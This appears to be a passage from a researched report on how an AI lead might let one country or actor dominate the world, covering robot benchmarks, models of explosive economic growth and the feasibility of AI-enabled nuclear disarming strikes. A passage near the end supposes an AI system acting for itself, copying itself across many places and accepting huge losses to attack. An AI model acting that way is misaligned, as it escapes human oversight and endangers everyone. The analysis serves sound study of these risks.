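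AI is also beginning to do physical work. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, then faced ten new scenes with the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor line. Nearly all the models' attempts to load a dishwasher failed, and no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine.

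Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could finish real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained separately.

Real robots are improving quickly too. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with two-armed machines, repeating each task 30 times. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which AI had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks, across five sets of robot tasks, that the best system can do at least four times out of five. That share is now 43%, up from 25% three months earlier. In the year before that, it rose by only eight percentage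 points. Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks that Playground follows on real machines remain unsolved.

If this continues, AI will start to speed up building and testing, which are the fixed part in Amdahl's law. Robots could assemble prototypes and run experiments day and night, and a factory could use as many as its owner could afford. But someone would first have to make the robots, in factories that people still mostly build, and only as fast as suppliers can deliver motors, metal and chips.

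## Outgrowing the rest of the world economically

A country whose robots could build more robots might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until it was far larger than any other. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. His conclusions are tentative, and he considers only the economics, not whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

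### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

At present a country can build machines much faster than it can raise people to operate them. If AI and robots could do every job, it could build its workers too, and use what they produced to build more. They would also do research, and every factory could use the better designs they found. Doubling the number of machines and workers might therefore more than double output.

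A simple equation for this kind of superexponential growth is dY/dt = kY², where Y is yearly output and k is the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate is then kY, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. The equation can be solved in four steps:

1. Divide both sides by Y², which gives (1/Y²) dY/dt = k.
2. The left side is the rate of change of −1/Y, so 1/Y falls by k every year.
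3. If output starts at Y0, then 1/Y = 1/Y0 − kt.
4. Turning both sides upside down gives Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t).

Output in the model becomes infinite when kY0t reaches 1, so an economy that starts larger gets there sooner. Suppose two blocs make up the whole world economy, start with 60 and 40 units of output, and neither trade nor copy each other. If the larger bloc initially grows at 3% a year, the smaller one initially grows at 2%. In the model, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite after about 33 years, and the smaller bloc's after 50.

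| Share of the time to the larger bloc's blow-up | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In any real economy, growth would have to slow well before this curve's blow-up. By the last row, the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold. If its energy use had grown as much, and nuclear reactors supplied the energy, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air.

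Davidson's argument holds even if there is a cap on how fast economies can grow, as long as growth gets fast enough before reaching it. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a leader whose economy is 50% bigger is about 14 years ahead. If both economies follow the same growth path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

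The strength of the feedback matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth accelerates whenever doubling all inputs, including research, more than doubles output. The evidence they use on how quickly new ideas get harder to find implies that this doubling would multiply output by about 2.5, which roughly corresponds to replacing Y² in the equation with Y^1.3. The larger bloc still pulls away, but its share is only about 80%, instead of 98%, by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

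### Trade and supply chains

Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so a country's growth depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the other 75% would outgrow it. In the equation, its share would be under 5% by the time the rest of the world was 90% of the way to its blow-up. A country or bloc that wants to outgrow the others must therefore start with more than half of world output.

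Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that point, and compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, raising the American share of the total from 25% to about 73%. The same rise would take China from a fifth to two-thirds. But Britain needed 400 years, and much of its rise came before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Britain had about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. A similar threefold rise would bring the United States to half and China to only 43%.

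The United States and its main allies already produce just over half of world output at market exchange rates, so they could form a bloc without waiting for AI to change any country's share. Adjusted for local prices, their share is only a little more than a third, and this figure may be a better guide to how many factories and robots a bloc could build.

Cooperation of this kind has begun. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its members include Japan, which makes equipment for chip factories, and Qatar, which invests in data centres.

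Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and any country that lost access to them would have to repeat years of engineering. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still produce more than half of the world total, and its output would soon recover if it was doubling every year or faster by then.

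This assumes that every bloc loses the same share of its output. If the bloc with 60 units lost two-thirds of its output and the bloc with 40 lost only half, both would have 20 and neither would outgrow the other. Slower growth would also give the others more time to react, because in the equation an economy cut to a third of its size takes three times as long to reach its blow-up. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. The leader could also use the threat of leaving to negotiate a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

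### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson finds the objection that other countries could copy the leader most convincing. Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. AI companies have copied one another too. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power on its answers, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

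Selling AI abroad would also spread industrial technology. If American companies had the best AI, they could earn a great deal by selling its services in other countries, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An American AI might show German workers how to convert a car plant to make robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax the business, and they would build the next generation of robots there too. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit.

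To stop its technology from spreading abroad, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales and make the country poorer in the short run. It already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In 2026 it also put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of the model's release, as Damon Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Blocking diffusion for long enough to outgrow the rest of the world would also mean restricting exports of robots, machine tools and drugs, and keeping out spies and hackers.

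Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies, since many Americans would object to making everyone poorer in order to dominate their allies. He thinks the United States and its allies would be more likely to extend the chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try, using obedient AI to run the government and block unwanted trade.

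### The danger of being next

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that some of its members could use against the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing anyone else.

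Davidson gives several reasons why the precedent might not deter a bloc. Its members might accept the risk, as people do when they stage a coup, or they might use AI to make binding promises to one another. They might also share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that no smaller faction could use to justify excluding the rest. A single country hardly faces this problem, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

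An alliance has no such government. By Davidson's figures, the United States would produce about half of the American-led bloc's output, so it would almost be able to outgrow its allies next. A shared belief in democracy might reassure them, but they would have good reason to keep some chip factories and AI of their own.

### How fast machines can reproduce

Daniel Kokotajlo is much more confident than Davidson that a leader could outgrow everyone. He argued to Davidson that people who copy a product have to take it apart, work out how to make it and re-equip a factory, all at human speed. If the leader's technology were advancing 100 times faster than normal, the copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. He thought even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if it had superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. In 2021 he had been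 less sure that slow leaks would preserve a lead.

Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. A German firm could use a Chinese model, or an American one if American companies were competing for customers. He also expects AI software to stop improving rapidly years before factories stop expanding, so other countries would get nearly equal AI in time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects industry to grow so fast that the leader would already own more than half the world's useful machinery by then.

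Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast industry could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He calculates that physical output would double about once a year if machines did all the work using 2017 methods and the economy put nearly everything it made into further growth. With construction delays, output would still double in well under two years. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, because extra factories would have no workers. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

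The start would be slower, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Minerals would not stop the expansion, since mining is only about 1% of output, but cheap oil would run out. Avoiding fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

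Binder assumes no new technology, so his automated economy grows at a steady rate. Once a leader's rivals had also automated, they would grow as fast as it did, and its output would stop rising relative to theirs. A two-year head start gives the leader two doublings, or four times the production. If a country with a quarter of world output quadrupled it while everyone else's stayed the same, it would have 57% of the total. It would need a head start of just over eight years to reach 99%.

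A single company would be much less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and that other companies catch up with its AI nine months later. To overtake everyone else in that time, the company would have to double these assets every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson later took the idea more seriously, because the company's AI might keep improving for some time before the nine months began. He still thinks it unlikely, partly because the company would have to keep its own government from intervening.

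An economic lead could also become permanent without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Using AI more widely produces data that improve it, and the profits pay for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, either diffusion and slow investment closed the gap, or even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. A follower had much better prospects if it responded while the gap was small. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably, so it may overstate how quickly any lead would grow.

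### Why many economists expect much less

Economists have doubted such forecasts for years. In 2021 Davidson wrote a report on whether AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, called that outcome very unlikely. At 30% growth, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years (Jones rounded this to 1,000). Average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Equipment owners and workers would also try to block changes that made their equipment or skills worthless.

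Jones's main argument was about bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Productivity like this has made food so cheap that agriculture has fallen from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. People spend most of their money on things that are still hard to produce. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

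Davidson replied that someone in 1600 could have dismissed today's 3% growth for the same reasons. He also pointed out that the world could become 100 times richer if everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year do now, and he thought this would not require much new physical infrastructure.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth, which they defined as world output rising more than 30% in a year. They thought few were likely to be decisive, and gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Regulation could prevent it, but probably only if countries cooperated for a very long time.

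Newer work has made the bottleneck argument more precise. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while all the others stayed the same:

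new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI became infinitely good at the mental work that accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple if σ is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In other models, growth accelerates much sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026)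 includes a simple simulation in which software research is fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of full automation and found that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically. Automating research without automating production might not be enough to do this. Most published forecasts don't consider full automation. The Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates that AI will raise output by 1% to 45%, all assuming that it can replace only some human work. The economist Robin Hanson assumed in 2001 that machines could do everything, and his model economy grew by 45% a year.

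But many economists expect fairly ordinary growth even if AI becomes extremely capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, finishing in February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. If that happened, the median economist expected the US economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% chance of a figure between 1% and 7%. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres as limits on growth. They disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

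Growth of 3.5% a year doubles output in 20 years, which is too slow for any country to outgrow the rest of the world. Binder thinks these objections don't apply to his forecast, because it is about physical production and not GDP. If people still had to do one task in every 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Jones and Tonetti's calculation of what infinitely productive machines would add does not allow for workers moving between tasks.

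GDP growth can understate a country's gain in power, because a product that becomes extremely cheap hardly shows up in GDP, as happened with corn. If a country could make a thousand times as many drones as its rivals, its growth rate might barely change, but it would have a large military advantage.

### Wealth and control

An actor could produce most of the world's goods without controlling the world. By Maddison's estimates, China had about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about 5%, yet Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42. In 1945 the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs, but it could not dictate Soviet policy.

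Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably develop the technology to disarm its rivals. In that case, the growing economy would be a means to military victory, and the route would involve attacking other countries.

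A country can get richer even as another outgrows it. In the example with 60 and 40 units, the smaller bloc's share falls to 2% while its output almost triples, so it can afford more soldiers and missiles than before. If it can also feed itself and generate its own power, the leader cannot force it to obey by cutting off trade. A weaker country that relies on the leader's AI to run its hospitals and power grid would be much more vulnerable.

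The leader's share of the world economy might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the rest of the world would gradually catch up, unless the leader had by then claimed most of the resources beyond Earth.

This route would leave the world's cities intact, but people could still lose their say in government. Binder points out that rulers have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people. If robots did all the work and most of the fighting, every government could be in that position, including that of the country that had outgrown the rest.

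## Disarming rivals that have nuclear weapons

Davidson conceded that wealth alone would not let a country dominate a nuclear power, but added that a country so far ahead would probably develop the technology to disarm its rivals. To disarm them, it would have to destroy their second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The obvious way to try is a counterforce strike, which targets an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. No country has ever tried to destroy a nuclear power's whole arsenal.

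### Why a few survivors are enough

Destroying most of an enemy's nuclear weapons would not be enough. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker has to do at the same time:

- Prevent launch on warning, in which a government fires its missiles as soon as satellites and radar detect an attack.
- Find and sink the enemy's missile submarines.
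- Find and destroy mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.
- Destroy every missile silo. The attacker knows where the silos are, but each one takes almost a direct hit.
- Shoot down whatever the enemy still manages to launch.
- Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use such weapons at all.

The target can still retaliate if only a few of its weapons survive. Suppose it has eight missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of sinking all eight. Otherwise at least one submarine survives, and it may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on AI and nuclear deterrence. To be 99% sure of sinking all eight, the attacker would need a 99.87% chance against each.

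Anyone trying to control the world would also have to disarm more than one country. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some have promised to defend one another. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* concentrates on the United States, China and Russia and mostly leaves out the other six.

### How AI could help the attacker

Well before the current debate about AI, some strategists thought nuclear arsenals were becoming vulnerable. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent. Countries protect their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by concealing them. Lieber and Press thought that more accurate weapons had undercut hardening and that better remote sensing had undercut concealment.

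The Cold War provides some evidence that a navy can track a rival's submarines. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale quotes an admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s and claimed to "know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at tracking them than most people realise, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

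Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make it possible to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. In Situational Awareness, he predicts that better sensors will find even today's quietest submarines, that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces from within, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He compares the likely advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so we can learn very little about deterrence from that war.

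Pimpale assumes that by the mid-2030s AI will do most programming and routine office work and much engineering design, and that either the United States or China will be clearly ahead. The argument does not require superintelligence. Pimpale thinks the six requirements have protected nuclear powers because meeting them all is ruinously expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If AI does most of the engineering, the leader could afford huge networks of surveillance satellites, large missile defences and much more accurate missiles.

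The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, so the country building missiles can always outspend the one trying to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the country building missiles has no such AI, the ratio drops to 0.1 and building more missiles becomes a losing strategy.

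Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build what a successful first strike requires. The surveillance network would take two to four years and the missile defences three to five. A strike would be easiest without warning in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and the mobile launchers are in their garrisons. But Pimpale acknowledges that a surprise attack depends on secrecy, and nobody can hide the construction of a vast missile defence.

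### Checking the engineering

Finding submarines is the most doubtful part of the plan. Pimpale thinks satellites could reveal many of them, using radar to detect their wakes on the surface and lasers to see some way below it, while underwater drones followed them. Specialists are much more skeptical. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez reviewed the technologies people mention most often, including space-based sensors, quantum sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process sounds from underwater microphones would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

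Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can use the same sensors and drones to protect their own submarines. Pimpale acknowledges that Stefanick expects new technology to help the submarines more than the hunters, but replies that AI could put one side many years ahead. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, forecasts measured in decades would be less reassuring. But seawater would still block radar and nearly all radio, and clouds would still block lasers.

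The expected savings also look optimistic. In the accounts Pimpale cites from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development made up 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22%, and building and launching the rockets the remaining 31–51%. Amdahl's law limits savings of money as well as time, so if AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale's argument needs a tenfold saving, which would also require the cost of building and launching to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

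Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of parts also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components cost perhaps a few thousand. AI could reduce engineering costs throughout the supply chain. But factories also depend on know-how that workers have never written down, and Pimpale considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme.

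The most ambitious item is a network of 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch, before they could release their warheads. Pimpale prices it at about $20 billion:

1. Each interceptor weighs about 1,000 kg, and launching it costs $100 per kg. For 100,000 interceptors, that comes to $10 billion.
2. Each interceptor costs about $100,000 to make, which adds another $10 billion.

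Both prices are forecasts. Pimpale puts the current cost of launching on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at about $1,600 per kg, which would raise the launch bill to $160 billion. An official US estimate from 1988 for a similar programme implies a price of $0.9–1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At these prices, the network would cost roughly $250–310 billion, and its owner would have to replace the satellites every few years.

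Launch prices have already fallen a long way without much help from AI. At the $22,000 per kg used by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), launching this network would have cost $2.2 trillion. A further drop is quite possible, but the rest of the saving depends on very cheap interceptors.

Other estimates for space-based defences are higher. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models constellations of several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, and puts the upfront cost at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. President Trump announced a total price of $175 billion for Golden Dome, his missile defence programme, which includes interceptors in space (Science News, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*). Winter-Levy mentions a possible $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

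Even 100,000 interceptors might be too few. Most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so Pimpale assumes that the attacker needs 10,000 in orbit for each missile fired from one place at about the same time. At that ratio, 100,000 interceptors could stop ten missiles, but a submarine carries 10 to 20. The attacker might need fewer interceptors per missile than Pimpale assumes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, puts the number at more than 1,600 for one North Korean missile, and at many times that for a modern missile with a shorter boost phase.

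### Stopping 100 surviving warheads

Suppose a first strike destroys nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces, but one submarine escapes and launches 100 warheads at the attacker's cities. The attacker's missile defence would have to stop them. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, on the website of the campaign group Space4Peace, gives a similar success rate of 57% in tests against "highly contrived" targets.

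If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting its target and misses are independent, n interceptors fired at the same warhead will all miss with a probability of 0.45ⁿ. In an attack with 100 warheads, the expected number that get through is therefore 100 × 0.45ⁿ. If each interceptor has a 95% chance of hitting, the expected number is 100 × 0.05ⁿ.

| Interceptors per warhead | Expected to get through at 55% | Chance of stopping all 100 at 55% | Expected to get through at 95% | Chance of stopping all 100 at 95% |
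|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Almost none | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20 | Almost none | 0.25 | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5% | Under 0.001 | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 43% | Under 0.001 | Over 99.9% |
| 12 | 0.007 | 99% | Under 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

If each interceptor has a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, firing two at each of 100 warheads would let about 20 through. Getting the expected number below one would take six interceptors per warhead, or two if the success rate were 95%. Even with six at 55%, there is a 57% chance that at least one warhead lands. At that same 55% rate, the 44 existing interceptors, each fired at a different warhead, would stop about 24 and leave 76.

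These calculations assume that shots are independent, so one miss does not make the next more likely. In practice, a software fault or a mistake about what the warheads look like could make every interceptor miss. If the chance of such a shared fault were 5%, at least five warheads would get through on average, however many interceptors the country fired.

The sums also assume no decoys. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defence could not tell apart from it, the defence would have to shoot at 1,000 objects. At six shots each, that would take 6,000 interceptors instead of 600. At the current price of about $70 million each, 600 would cost $42 billion and 6,000 would cost $420 billion. Pimpale thinks that AI and better contracting could cut the price to $3 million, reducing the totals to $1.8 billion and $18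 billion. These totals exclude the interceptors' silos, which now cost about $21 million each. Pimpale doubts that AI would make silos much cheaper.

Decoys also raise the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of the interceptors divided by the cost of the missile. If the attacker has to fire six $100,000 interceptors at a $1 million missile with one warhead, it spends $600,000, and the ratio of 0.6 favours the attacker. With nine good decoys per warhead, it spends $6 million, and the ratio rises to 6. Against missiles with decoys, cheap interceptors therefore give the attacker a cost advantage only if they are also very accurate or can recognise decoys. AI might help with that, although an enemy can hide what its decoys look like or stage missile tests that mislead an AI trained on them.

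Physicists have been sceptical of national missile defence for decades. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the subject for the American Physical Society. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the society's assessment was that the current system should not be expected, within 15 years, to cope reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with a similar conclusion in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

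Aschenbrenner relies on a more encouraging example, Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. The Union of Concerned Scientists denies that such successes are evidence for Golden Dome, because Israel is a small country, many of the weapons were slow, and none carried a nuclear warhead. In a nuclear attack, a 99% success rate would still let through one warhead in every hundred.

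### Why deterrence might hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that second-strike forces will probably survive advances in AI, mainly because hiding is easier than finding. A country can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale agrees that a country could protect its mobile launchers with such methods within months, but thinks that better satellites would force it to hide them in more and more elaborate tunnels, until they were no longer cheap and mobile enough to be useful.

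Fearon pointed out that an attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation. Even a trial cyber attack on the enemy's command network would be dangerous, because the enemy might mistake it for the start of a war. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had found every weapon and identified every decoy.

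Killing a country's leaders would not necessarily prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand so that someone could order a launch even if the leadership was dead.

How certain an attacker must be of success is partly a political question. Many academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But the American government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent, because a small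 chance of retaliation is frightening enough. On that view, no sane leader would order the attack Pimpale describes unless it was almost certain to prevent retaliation.

A country might hope to gain from nuclear superiority without using its weapons. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, argue that this hope rests on confusing deterrence, which discourages an enemy from acting, with compellence, which forces it to act. Deterrence requires only a force that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. They examined four crises that supporters of superiority often cite, from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, and concluded that leaders found superiority irrelevant at best. In 1962, for example, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but President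 Kennedy still secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

This is good evidence that having more weapons does not let a country dictate to a nuclear rival. It is weaker evidence about Pimpale's scenario, because none of those leaders could be confident of destroying every enemy weapon. If one ever could, the other side might give in without a fight, as Pimpale suggests. Preble and Ruiz argue that rivals would see such a capability coming and take measures against it. China, for instance, expanded its arsenal from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to American estimates that Pimpale cites.

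A rival that has lost its nuclear weapons can still be hard to rule. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents that had far worse technology and no nuclear weapons.

### Whether deterrence only buys time

Whether an attacker could disarm a nuclear rival depends heavily on how fast each side can react. Pimpale expects the attacker to build its surveillance network in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with AI doing almost all the design work. The attacker might then be able to find submarines before their owner could replace them. But Pimpale puts the current American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If that lead stayed the same, then about seven months into a two-to-five-year project, China would have AI as capable as the United States had at the start, and most of the construction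 would still be to come. China could then use that AI to improve its decoys, missiles and communications.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are most worried about a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Other countries would notice the United States building an enormous missile defence, but might not notice if it suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. Even then, soldiers and officials would need time to test the new methods, change their plans and persuade a president to take the risk.

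*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly buy a country time, and that the time is useful only if it can develop or obtain advanced AI. The essay considers three kinds of target for the United States:

- China would probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces.
- Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Its economy and army might become so outdated that the state collapsed, as the Soviet Union did, without anyone attacking it.
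- The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

The conclusion about Russia is less certain than it sounds, because a government facing collapse would still have its warheads and could use them to demand food, money or technology. Poverty may not bring down the government at all, since North Korea's rulers have survived decades of it.

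Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the first country to build AGI will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they expect weaker countries to take risks to preserve it. These countries might let junior commanders launch missiles, or build machines that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. A desperate state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and wreck the global climate, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily disable nuclear arsenals, partly because the weapons are simple and are not connected to computer networks.

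Their first case still leaves the leader with a great deal of power. Nuclear weapons protect the country that has them from invasion, but American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not consider Ukraine worth a nuclear war. A country with AGI could therefore win one proxy war after another while leaving nuclear states alone. It might dominate most of the countries that have no nuclear weapons or nuclear allies. That is far short of controlling the world, but it might be enough for many rulers.

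An AI system acting for itself would be harder to deter than a government. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observed that such a system could keep copies of itself in many places and might accept the loss of 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The author agreed that an actor that cares little about its current people and cities needs a much smaller advantage before it will attack. The same could be true of a dictator who no longer depended on human workers and soldiers.

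### How many people a disarming strike would kill

Estimates of the deaths from a "successful" strike, one that provokes no retaliation, range from tens of thousands to more than 20 million. Pimpale takes the high figures from a 1986 study of a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces with half-megaton warheads. The blasts at the missile silos would have killed 100,000–200,000 people, because most silos are far from cities, but fallout would have killed 2.2–14.9 million more. Attacks on bomber bases, which tend to be closer to cities, would have killed another 4.2–6.7 million. The total is about 6.5–22 million, ignoring any overlap.

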